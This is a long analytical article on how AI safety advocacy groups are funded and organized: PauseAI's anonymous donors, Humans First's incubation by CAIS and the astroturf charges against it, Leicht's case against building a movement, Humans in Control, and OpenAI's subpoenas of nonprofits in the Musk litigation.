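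The rest depends on trust. Donors answer the questions themselves, the board considers the answers in private, and the policy does not commit the board to reporting how many gifts it refuses or returns. Because PauseAI UK does political work, it is not a registered charity and does not have to make the extra disclosures that charities do. Miller also won't say who has *not* given. There are so few likely donors that people could identify the real ones by elimination. A reporter who asked whether a particular AI investor was paying for the protests would therefore get no answer, even if that investor had given nothing.

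The board is also not independent of the organization, because Miller's salary depends on the gifts he helps to approve. All four members have a strong reason to be careful, since they would be embarrassed if a donor turned out to be an AI company, but they would be more willing to accept a doubtful gift if the alternative was closing the office.

PauseAI UK could make its policy easier to verify without naming anyone. It could publish the share of its income that comes from anonymous donors, the approximate size of the largest gift, and the number of donors with large stakes in AI. An outside accountant could confirm these figures. There are so few potential donors that exact sums could identify them, so PauseAI UK would have to give ranges.

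None of this makes PauseAI UK astroturf under Walker's definition. It tells the public that some of its donors are secret and does not misrepresent where the campaign came from. Miller would prefer to publish every donation. He finds it a little embarrassing that a group trying to make a pause respectable has backers who won't support it openly. But he explained that much of the money on offer comes only on condition of anonymity, and "beggars can't be choosers." The change in the network's structure makes the problem worse, because money that once reached the British chapter through PauseAI Global, which publishes a list of its donors, can now come directly from an unnamed donor.

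### Why some funders stay away

American charity law discourages some donors. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, an appeal to effective altruists, Elmore described her group as a political organization that many common sources of charitable funding exclude. She had started with gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from individuals, which let her leave her job and organize protests.

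One reason Miller gives for donors' secrecy is that some also want to fund think tanks and lobbyists who don't want any association with grassroots campaigners. These donors are willing to fund PauseAI but think that doing so openly would harm their other projects.

PauseAI's leaders acknowledge that many people in AI safety also doubt the group's work is useful, because they think public opinion has little influence on decisions about AI or that nobody can build a strong movement in the time available. Some expect such a movement to turn against technology in general. Others think a pause is impossible whatever the public wants.

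These doubts matter more when a single funder dominates the field. Early in 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, through what is now Coefficient Giving. Todd, who had just helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding several categories of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Good Ventures might avoid funding street protests for similar reasons, but this is a guess.

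Elmore's harsher explanation is that Coefficient Giving gave her "the runaround" because it wants Anthropic to win the race to build powerful AI. Her suspicion is understandable, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but as a disappointed applicant she is not a reliable witness to the funder's motives. Doubts about protest, or about PauseAI US in particular, would have led to the same refusal.

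Whether funders sympathize with PauseAI's aims may matter more than whether they dislike protest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, favors speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Elmore names the fund among her supporters, along with the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for restrictions. Both are willing to fund protest by people with roughly the same aims as their own.

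Elmore's conduct keeps some donors away. She has said that her posts on X represent the worldview of PauseAI US. One critic, who accuses her of unfair personal attacks on him and others, said in 2026 that he would never give to PauseAI US while she was associated with it. He would not give to PauseAI Global either while it shared her group's name and, in his view, failed to explain how close the two had once been. He had, however, told people with different priorities that donating to PauseAI US made sense for them. Another participant in the discussion liked many of Elmore's posts, and especially her independence from effective altruism. PauseAI Global's staff replied that the two organizations were separate and promised a fuller account of their history. Donors and reporters who see the shared name will keep judging the groups together, even though legal independence protects each group's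 funds.

### Is grassroots work underfunded?

Vael Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, published on November 25, that donors have badly neglected grassroots groups, both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4), compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in the field, given its urgency and potential. Gates thinks little time is left to slow AI down and that groups need money within weeks, and warns that a group short of money can become too cautious to try the ambitious work that would justify funding it.

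Gates is not a neutral judge, having founded Humans in Control, one of the groups that need money. Most of the groups described in the article wrote their own entries, and nobody checked the claims independently. Still, by its leaders' account, PauseAI spent less than a tenth as much in about three years as Just Stop Oil did in a little over two.

A small budget doesn't prove that a bigger one would achieve much. The best evidence that it would is PauseAI's report that about two hundred people apply to volunteer every month and that, across the network, volunteers arrive faster than it can take them in. If that is right, another organizer would have volunteers to organize from the first day. Fournes, who was asking for funding at the time, said he was more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years.

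PauseAI UK's own growth figures are a reason for more patience. Attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, growing from 300 people to the million-person march that the chapter describes as one route to a pause would take almost twelve more doublings, or nearly seven years. The chapter's scenario gets there sooner because an AI catastrophe frightens the public into joining. In that case, extra money would be most useful as preparation for a catastrophe that might not happen.

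Gates's argument about scarcity also applies to the terms on which groups accept money. PauseAI UK agreed to keep donors' names secret because it had few alternatives, much as the NAACP had no other foundation to turn to in 1930. With more donors, it could insist on publishing their names.

### The co-optation objection

Even a well-funded movement could end up serving the companies it opposes. During the online debate over PauseAI's 2026 fundraising appeal, one participant relayed an argument to this effect from a private group chat, without endorsing its conclusion. According to the argument, campaigns to stop AI create a lot of political will, but the people who run them are not very skilled politically, so more skilled operators will take over that political will and use it for something else. The participant's historical example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, an American regulator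 that was meant to protect the public from the railroads but arguably ended up helping them suppress competition.

In the AI version, the leading companies form a consortium that claims to regulate the industry. They get the consortium a seat on the panel that decides which research to allow. The panel bans everyone else's research but lets theirs continue under an exemption for safety research. The public gets a treaty that looks like the one PauseAI asked for, but the race to build dangerous systems continues among fewer companies.

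Another participant replied that this would still be better than no regulation, because it would reduce the race. The first participant answered that it could entrench the companies further or leave China alone in the lead, making good rules harder to pass later. He also said that someone in the chat had preferred private diplomacy, which would be harder for outsiders to hijack. But private diplomacy also has a weakness, since the companies are already good at it.

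PauseAI's staff accepted that good intentions weren't enough and they had to show their movement could resist a takeover. They said they were building an organized constituency rather than a crowd that shares a grievance. A single clear demand would make it obvious if someone tried to substitute another, and they would need allies who write policy to check draft laws for loopholes. They also relied on training volunteers to distrust the industry's promises, and on staying out of party politics. As an example, a volunteer director of PauseAI Australia said that when he proposed ethical investment guidelines at a meeting of national chapters, a colleague who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could make a sham of them, as they had of environmental labels.

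That story shows that some volunteers are alert to the danger inside their own meetings, but the objection is mostly about what happens outside them, where PauseAI's charter and brand license don't apply. A company can tell legislators that the public wants AI regulated, and that it has a bill ready, without infiltrating PauseAI. PauseAI could denounce the bill, but its supporters might not all agree. Another of the Australian chapter's directors estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. Many of them might be satisfied with a law that protected jobs or restricted data centers but left the most powerful systems unregulated.

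## Humans First: a movement started by an AI safety organization

Humans First began in early 2026 as a campaign for AI safety, and by July it was leading protests against data centers. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches and lobbies on the dangers of AI, incorporated the group. CAIS also lent it money to get started, which makes it an incubated group. Critics have called it astroturf since the month it launched.

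### How CAIS started the group

Joe Allen, a former concert rigger, covered AI for *War Room*, the podcast of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. He mainly objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits, which he thinks many Silicon Valley leaders hold. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First." That year he met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, the managing director and executive director of CAIS. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen says they began discussing a new organization that summer. He thought AI safety researchers exaggerated the danger, but agreed that conservatives would take up the issue if someone explained it to them.

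In January 2026 Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, a CAIS associate, incorporated the organization in California. They planned a nonpartisan movement with a left and a right coalition, and people at CAIS asked others in AI safety who could lead the right coalition. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer. After her years with Tea Party Express, Kremer had founded several pro-Trump groups and helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organized events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left coalition.

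Humans First launched publicly in March and held nine town halls that month, according to Spitfire News, an independent newsletter. In Florida, Kremer led supporters to the office of the state House speaker to demand a vote on a bill that would require children to get a parent's permission before opening accounts with chatbot companions. In a New York church hall, organizers asked politicians to pledge not to take money from 11 AI companies or their largest investors. Between 50 and 75 people came, and they appeared to lean liberal. All three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organizing, while Allen sat in a back corner.

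During that meeting David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay on X that attacked Humans First as a front for effective altruists. X counted more than 21 million views of the post, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling."

Exactly a month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as its chair. She said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the original plan was a great idea but the left and right operate too differently. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the attacks also seem to have played a significant role in the change. Trump listens to some of the critics and tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats.

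Allen left because of the split. He admitted that nonpartisanship might be "a pipe dream," but he had wanted a home for people who distrusted both parties. McCoy has left too. In August the left coalition was still becoming a separate organization, and neither half had announced an executive director.

### Data center protests, a bus tour and a platform

The conservative movement Humans First focused first on AI models. In May it organized a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before companies release them. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) notes that the prevailing view in the White House was instead that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light.

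It then turned to data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. In June it announced a day of protest on July 18 with rallies in at least 13 places, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Kremer compared the anger to the early Tea Party. E&E News' *The right rises against data centers* later reported plans for protests in 37 states, including at least 18 rallies in Texas, and The Daily Signal's *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* reported a higher final count.

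Many of these protests were probably small. Steidler, in *On the Ground at the "National" Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, counted two people at the start of the protest in Charles Town, West Virginia, and at most 15 before he left a little over half an hour later. He supports data centers, which might have biased his count, but a reporter at a New Jersey protest also counted only a little over 30 people. If those two sites were typical, 142 protests would have drawn between 1,700 and 4,300 people. By comparison, at least 440,000 people attended the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009.

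In August Kremer announced a "Data Center Revolt" bus tour, a method she had also used with Tea Party Express. She argued that residents were subsidizing wealthy corporations without having a say, according to Parks (2026) in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*. Talcott (2026) reported in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers* that the tour went through states with important midterm races, where Republican candidates were already caught between Trump's support for data centers and voters' dislike of them. Kremer was making her own party's campaign harder while sitting on the Republican National Committee. The bus had reached Lincoln, Illinois, by late September, according to Raju (2026) in *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*.

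On October 16, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that includes export controls and visa restrictions, according to Gold (2026) in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*.

Data centers then became one of the main subjects of the November midterms. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election had records favorable to AI. Newsweek doesn't say what share of the Republicans who kept their seats had such records, so the figure can't show that those records made anyone lose. There is even less evidence about what Humans First contributed. In May, two months before the group's day of protest, seven in ten Americans already opposed having an AI data center built in their community.

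### The astroturf charge

Jordan Schachtel, who publishes a newsletter called The Dossier, wrote the essay that Sacks shared. By August he was also a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-industry group. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he argues that effective altruists wanted AI regulation, knew that conservatives distrusted them, and so built "a vehicle that didn't look like it came from them." His evidence is that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated Humans First without advertising their jobs at CAIS, that they set up a companion lobbying organization two months later, and that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. He adds that the group's early Instagram posts featured staff of organizations close to effective altruism rather than ordinary people.

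Most of these claims are supported. Transformer confirms who incorporated the group and reports that Coefficient Giving donated more than $10.5 million to CAIS between November 2022 and early 2024. The two totals may cover different periods, which would explain the difference.

Schachtel's claim of concealment is only partly right. When the Spitfire News reporter asked at the New York meeting where the money came from, an organizer said that CAIS had incubated the group. Another organizer, Jeremy Ornstein, described the loan in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, an NBC News story copied by NBC News Clone. He said Humans First would repay it after raising donations from individuals. But Schachtel says the group's website did not name its founders from CAIS, so a visitor who didn't ask might not have learned of the connection.

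He also calls Humans First "a censorship vehicle" but cites no proposal by the group to restrict what AI systems may say to adults. The group's main demands that month concerned political donations and children's chatbot accounts. Spitfire News objected, on better grounds, that enforcing the Florida bill would probably require adults to prove their age with identity documents.

Allen doesn't seem to have been recruited as a front man, since he was using the group's name before his talks with CAIS began. He told NBC News that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged." Even Schachtel concedes that the skepticism of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck might be genuine, and says the organizers "didn't build these views. They harvested them." A campaign that draws on existing views may still mislead people about who is running it, but it isn't inventing public discontent.

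Later versions of the charge were weaker. In June a researcher at the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, objected that Humans First used a progressive fundraising platform. The platform only processes other people's donations, and the group had a left wing until April. The Daily Wire claimed that Humans First had retreated from its "America First" position by describing itself as nonpartisan, but the group was nonpartisan in March and became "America First" in April. Logan Dobson of the political consultancy Targeted Victory said, apparently wrongly, that photos of the group's protesters were AI-generated.

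### Kremer's answers and the loan

Kremer told the Washington Examiner in May that Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, and that she didn't know him. She added that he hadn't given to CAIS for several years and that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined. She told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier, and that nobody could think she was for sale given her conservative record.

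Nobody has produced evidence of a direct gift from Moskovitz to Humans First, so her denial may be literally accurate. His money could still have reached the group through CAIS, but CAIS has had other income and may have spent Coefficient Giving's grants before it made the loan. "Several years" is an exaggeration if those grants continued into early 2024, a little over two years before she spoke.

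Kremer's account of the separation is more misleading. Humans First was a legally separate organization from January, but people at CAIS were looking for someone to lead its conservative half when they got her name, and CAIS is still its creditor. Her unfamiliarity with effective altruism does little to answer critics who suspected she might be the *unwitting* face of somebody else's campaign. Her record is good evidence that she won't take orders from liberal donors, but it isn't evidence about who funds Humans First.

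In the summer Kremer said that Humans First had not repaid the loan and would step up its fundraising to do so over the next several months. She would not say how large the loan was. The group did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders, and CAIS did not respond to requests for comment.

The size of the loan matters because $50,000 would have paid for little more than the town halls, while $2 million might have paid for everything the group has done. Repayment matters too, because CAIS will have been a patron only at the beginning if Humans First pays it back out of small donations, but the loan will have been a grant if CAIS writes it off. In the meantime, Humans First owes money to an organization whose policy goals it is supposed to be free to ignore. CAIS's public tax returns must include the total it has lent, so an approximate figure may come out in a year or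 two.

### The protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey

A reporter from Transformer attended the July 18 protest in Kenilworth, where CoreWeave is planning a data center. Residents of the surrounding county had already been speaking at council meetings and holding small demonstrations. One of them, Renee Spaziani, said she decided to help organize the event after twice seeing an ad on Facebook. The reporter found no record that Humans First had paid for such ads, only posts inviting local groups to sign up.

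Spaziani learned from a journalist that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. Some progressives had emailed her beforehand with concerns about the group's conservative ties, but she dismissed their concerns and said her focus was the data center. None of the other protesters who spoke to the reporter seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. They included Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Most of them stayed and marched to the site despite heavy rain and smoke from Canadian wildfires.

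Steidler also saw signs of mixed politics in Charles Town, including a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate, and took them as proof that Humans First isn't really conservative. A simpler explanation is that the group let anyone sign up, since a sponsor staging a conservative revolt would have checked what participants wore.

People were still protesting against CoreWeave outside Kenilworth's municipal building on October 21, according to a photo caption in Newsweek.

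### Two sets of answers to the four tests

The national organization and the Kenilworth protest shared a name for one day, but the four tests give different answers for each.

| Test | National organization | Kenilworth protest |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hide its sponsor? | Partly: organizers named CAIS when asked, but not the size of the loan or any other funder | No sign of a sponsor beyond the use of a name and a date |
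| Do participants hold the view without pay? | Allen did; less clear for Kremer and the staff | Yes |
| Who sets the goals? | At first CAIS staff and Allen, since April Kremer and her team | The residents |
| Does it state its numbers truthfully? | The count of protests seems accurate, but includes events that other groups organized | It made no claim that needed checking |

It is unclear whether Kremer passes the second test, because AI was a new subject for her when Humans First recruited her. She says stories about chatbots manipulating children drew her in, and she may well believe everything she now says. But nothing in her earlier career shows that she held these views before the money came. Allen easily passes the test, but he left.

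The group's goals have moved away from CAIS's since April. Jason Hausenloy, CAIS's policy lead, said in a personal capacity that the two organizations agreed on giving ordinary Americans a say, a goal vague enough to fit almost any program. An AI safety lab has no obvious reason to want a campaign against data centers to run through swing states just before an election, or to ask for visa restrictions. If CAIS hoped the loan would give it control, it seems to have gotten little. The recruited leader took over the sponsor's project. This isn't movement capture, because the group had no established priorities for a funder to change.

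On the first test, news coverage has made the group's disclosure worse. By July, E&E News and Steidler were both calling Kremer the founder of Humans First, and The Daily Signal called her a co-founder. Readers of those accounts would not learn that CAIS was involved. This could have happened without Kremer or the group saying anything false, but if either did, it would matter a great deal under Walker's definition of astroturfing. The group could easily correct the impression by adding a sentence to its website about CAIS and the amount of the loan.

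The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* defends the arrangement. It says effective altruists fostered the group and then handed it over to conservatives, which "sounds like coalition-building, not deceit." The handover did happen, and it is a fair reply to the claim that liberals secretly run Humans First today, but it doesn't excuse the silence about the loan. The magazine, which opposes data centers, also says that fighting them was the group's purpose from the start. It says the May letter asked Trump to slow their construction, but the letter asked him to vet AI models.

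### Leicht's case against building a movement

In early September 2025, when Allen and CAIS were already talking, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that incubating a movement would damage the public support AI regulation already had.

His argument starts from the premise that politicians treat activists as evidence of what other voters think. A senator who hears from 5,000 angry people cares less about their votes than about the much larger number of voters she thinks feel the same way. If she learns that an organization with a stake in the issue recruited them, they become weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. Opponents of regulation can then claim that activists nobody recruited were recruited too, and she can't easily tell the two groups apart.

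Suppose 1,000 people call a senator on their own initiative, and she assumes that each speaks for 100 voters, so she concludes that 100,000 voters care. An AI safety group then recruits 200 more callers, its role becomes public, and a lobbyist tells her that all 1,200 calls were manufactured. If she counts each recruited caller as only one voter, her estimate is 1,200 if the lobbyist is right and 100,200 if not. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she averages them to get 50,700, so recruiting the extra callers has roughly halved her estimate of public support.

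Leicht's real example was the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to reject in the summer of 2025. Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had led the opposition on the right, and senators believed that the anger behind it was real. Leicht thinks that if AI safety groups had already been organizing the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the calls opposing it to those groups. PauseAI had also campaigned against the moratorium, but he considered its role too small to discredit the rest of the opposition. He also reported that senior administration officials were already watching who funded AI safety groups and dismissing advice they could link to the major donors.

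Leicht also argued that a movement needs a simple demand that stays the same, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. He therefore expected more popular causes close to AI safety, such as jobs, the environment or general dislike of technology companies, to take over. He also thought a movement's worst moments would discredit expert groups. Radical activists can help moderates, he noted, but only if the public sees the two as clearly separate, which would be difficult for groups with the same funders.

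He recommended narrow organizations that speak for a real constituency on an issue it cares about. His example was Encode, which had used its standing as a youth group to campaign for laws against sexual images of children.

### Replies to Leicht

McCoy replied in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* while he still led the left coalition of Humans First. He called Leicht's view a kind of "anti-politics." He argued that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that the organized groups that show up will determine what those laws contain. AI safety advocates can't match the industry's money, he said, so they need allies who have votes. McCoy's job depended on this being true, but the argument is strong because it gives a reason to doubt Leicht's assumption that existing support, if left alone, will still be there when a bill comes up.

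Others answered the objection that popular causes would take over. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and worries most about extinction, said advocates had to "take side roads" through people's concerns about children and data centers. In a poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group, so the issue may never reach the agenda on its own. Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to explain AI risk, objected that a small group of similar people had been deciding what was good for everyone else.

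Sherman's history is awkward for this side. CAIS had hired him to direct public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the right reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down." He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had predicted this sort of association. The counterargument is that people will be angry whether or not anyone organizes them, and that a movement offers them something better to do than violence.

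None of these replies addresses Leicht's claim about discredit. He anticipated the most direct answer, that votes count no matter who did the organizing, and replied that politicians treat activists as a sign of a wider mood. That is true, but politicians also have other evidence. If the senator in the example had a poll showing that 70 percent of her voters agreed with the callers, the lobbyist's story would hardly matter. Leicht's argument is strongest when activists are the only evidence of what the public thinks, or when a poll shows broad agreement but not whether anyone feels strongly.

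Humans First supports part of the prediction. Its opponents found the link to CAIS within weeks of the launch, and their attacks over it probably helped break up the nonpartisan coalition. They also made the same charge against people CAIS had never met. On July 23, Curtis (2026) applied it to the whole conservative revolt in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. Dobson's remark about fake photos implied that real protesters did not exist.

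There is little sign that this reduced opposition to data centers. More than 60 Trump allies signed the May letter two months after the essay spread. New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on data center construction the week of the protests, and candidates in both parties ran against data centers in the fall. According to Transformer, the criticism circulated mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington. It would do the most harm in those conversations, since the White House decides whether to vet AI models. We can't know what the president's advisers would have told him if the letter had come from a group without ties to CAIS.

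Data centers are also an easy case for Leicht's critics. A politician can see a building site and the neighbors who object to it, and doesn't need a national group to tell her the anger is real. Leicht wanted to protect support for testing unreleased AI models, which is less visible and easier to dismiss.

His prediction that more popular causes would take over has been more accurate. Within six months, the most visible work of a group founded for AI safety was about land, water and electricity. Kremer connects the subjects, saying that AI "could wipe us off the face of the planet," and she was still meeting members of Congress about AI safety in July. Blocking enough data centers might also slow AI development. But if CoreWeave builds in another town instead of Kenilworth, the residents will have won without making AI safer.

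### Humans in Control

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, the same month that CAIS staff incorporated Humans First. Like Humans First, it wants to build a cross-partisan movement for AI safety, but it was more open about seeking money from people who already worried about AI. In an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, it asked readers for donations, volunteers and introductions to donors, and explained what each kind of gift would pay for.

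The announcement also reported that Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org who had helped organize the People's Climate March, succeeded Gates as executive director on August 10. Gates thought someone with more experience of grassroots organizing should lead next. Warnow had come to the group because he was worried about advanced AI, and he worked with Gates's team before taking over. Both groups passed to a veteran of another movement, but Humans in Control kept its mission and strategy, while Humans First changed its politics and lost both Allen and McCoy.

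One reason may be that Humans in Control had written down what it wanted. Its long-term goal is an international agreement banning the development of superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. Before then, it hopes to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential primaries, and it is organizing in states likely to vote early. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams. The group acknowledges that volunteers might campaign for policies that don't reduce the main risks, and says it relies on training and clear messages to prevent this. Leicht doubts that such discipline can last, and the group is too new to have shown that it can.

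Its rules on gifts allow donations from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. The ban doesn't cover Moskovitz's foundation, so the group could accept the kind of money that got CAIS into trouble. The announcement identifies whom Humans in Control asked for donations, but not who gave or how much.

It also presents itself differently to different audiences. On its public donation page, Humans in Control describes a movement to protect children, families and communities from unchecked AI, and mentions content harmful to children before keeping control of AI. The LessWrong announcement gives much more space to superintelligence and the treaty. Charities commonly tailor their appeals this way, and both pages are public. But a parent who donates out of concern about chatbots may be surprised by the organization's ultimate goals.

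Humans in Control has drawn far less hostile attention than Humans First. Its openness might explain that, but it has also been a much less attractive target because it has not recruited Trump's allies or sent a bus through the swing states.

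## The claim that AI safety advocacy is a paid campaign

Critics of Humans First could name its sponsor, but in 2025 OpenAI only suspected that Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was secretly funding several small nonprofits. It used the lawsuit to demand their records. That November David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the much broader accusation that wealthy donors had paid to make Americans distrust AI. More accusations followed in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee resigned with a public warning.

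### The subpoenas

Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, according to PBS. He later sued, accusing its leaders of turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business, and asked a federal court in Oakland to stop the company from restructuring. In December 2024 Encode asked to file an amicus brief, a statement to the court from someone who is not a party to the case. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) supported only Musk's request to block the restructuring. Musk's side consented to the brief, but OpenAI did not. In a press release, Encode (2024) argued that the restructuring would undermine OpenAI's commitment to put public safety first.

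In April 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassing the company with misleading attacks in the media and a "sham bid" of about $97 billion to buy it. The judge let these claims proceed that August, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). This gave OpenAI a legal reason to look for people who had helped Musk. OpenAI was also interested in Meta because Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg about financing the bid. Fortune (2026) reported that court filings indicate neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent.

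OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). The Midas Project is a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston. It had helped produce a 50-page report on OpenAI's history and had organized an open letter about the company's restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed. On August 19 a process server went to Johnston's home in Oklahoma while he was in California.

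A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with his subpoena at dinnertime. Calvin waited to tell the full story until California's governor had signed SB 53, a law Encode had worked on that covers transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the nine document requests. The blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of OpenAI, reprinted them in full in *OpenAI #15*.

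| Request | Subject | Limited to Musk, Meta or their associates? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Musk's involvement in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2, 3 | Coordination and communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes, but also covers the Future of Life Institute |
| 4 | Gifts, loans or investments from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and structure, and any change to them | No |
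| 7 | SB 53 and its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Musk's involvement in the open letter | Yes |
| 9 | Musk's bid for OpenAI, or any other bid | Mostly |

### Kwon's reasons and the groups' replies

Kwon said it was odd for a safety organization to side with Musk, and that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone with a competing commercial interest. Kwon called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said that lawyers usually begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, had been blunter, telling reporters that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funders, according to The Decoder.

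Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to anyone there. He conceded that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked only about Encode's funders and its contacts with Musk. He objected mainly to the personal subpoena and to request 7, which would have given OpenAI his private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees about a bill still before the legislature. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards. Field writes that OpenAI fought the bill publicly, and Calvin says the company asked the governor to waive the bill's requirements for any developer that does evaluation work with the federal government.

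The Midas Project had not filed anything in Musk's case. Kwon justified the subpoena by saying that the group and others, "some of them suddenly newly formed," had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. But people could oppose the restructuring for reasons unrelated to Musk. Judith Bell, chief impact officer of the San Francisco Foundation, explained in NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that the foundation objected because OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose. The foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

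Michael Page, a former litigator, made the most detailed legal case against the subpoenas. He had worked at OpenAI and campaigned with several of the groups, so he was not neutral. He pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding, that Delaware's attorney general had also filed an amicus brief, and that Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had all publicly criticized Musk. Page accepted that OpenAI was entitled to evidence about Musk's alleged harassment, as long as its requests were narrow and well founded, but he did not think it had a general right to know who funded its critics.

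American courts have often protected donors' names, even from governments. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The charity that brought the case was the sister organization of Americans for Prosperity, one of the Tea Party's sponsors.

A less sinister explanation is that OpenAI's outside lawyers were aggressive and loosely supervised. The journalist Timothy Lee thought this was plausible, although he said he had never seen a company behave this way in 20 years of covering such cases. It would explain why the requests were so broad, but not why Kwon defended them after they became public. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, openly criticized the company, writing that "this doesn't seem great."

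### What came of the subpoenas

Kwon did not cite any payment from Musk to Encode or The Midas Project. Johnston said The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, as its tax return showed, so if Musk was the funder, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it." The only group on the list with a known financial connection to Musk is the Future of Life Institute. He funded its first grant program long before the lawsuit.

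None of this rules out a secret gift through an intermediary. But Musk was a party to the case, so OpenAI could also demand evidence from him. That would have made it risky for Calvin to lie about a large payment to a three-person nonprofit.

The groups handed over much less than OpenAI wanted. Calvin's lawyers objected to the request for his private communications and, he says, never got a reply. Kwon said Calvin's side had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He wrote that "discovery is now closed, and that's that," although most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered.

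The magistrate judge had grown wary of how much evidence OpenAI was seeking. On August 29, 2025, the judge blocked further discovery about Musk's bid and Meta's role in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). That order dealt with the takeover bid, so it doesn't establish whether OpenAI could have made Encode name its donors, although critics of the subpoenas cite the court's displeasure.

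OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. In May 2026, an advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Elon Musk had sued the company too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It also did not decide whether anyone had secretly funded OpenAI's critics.

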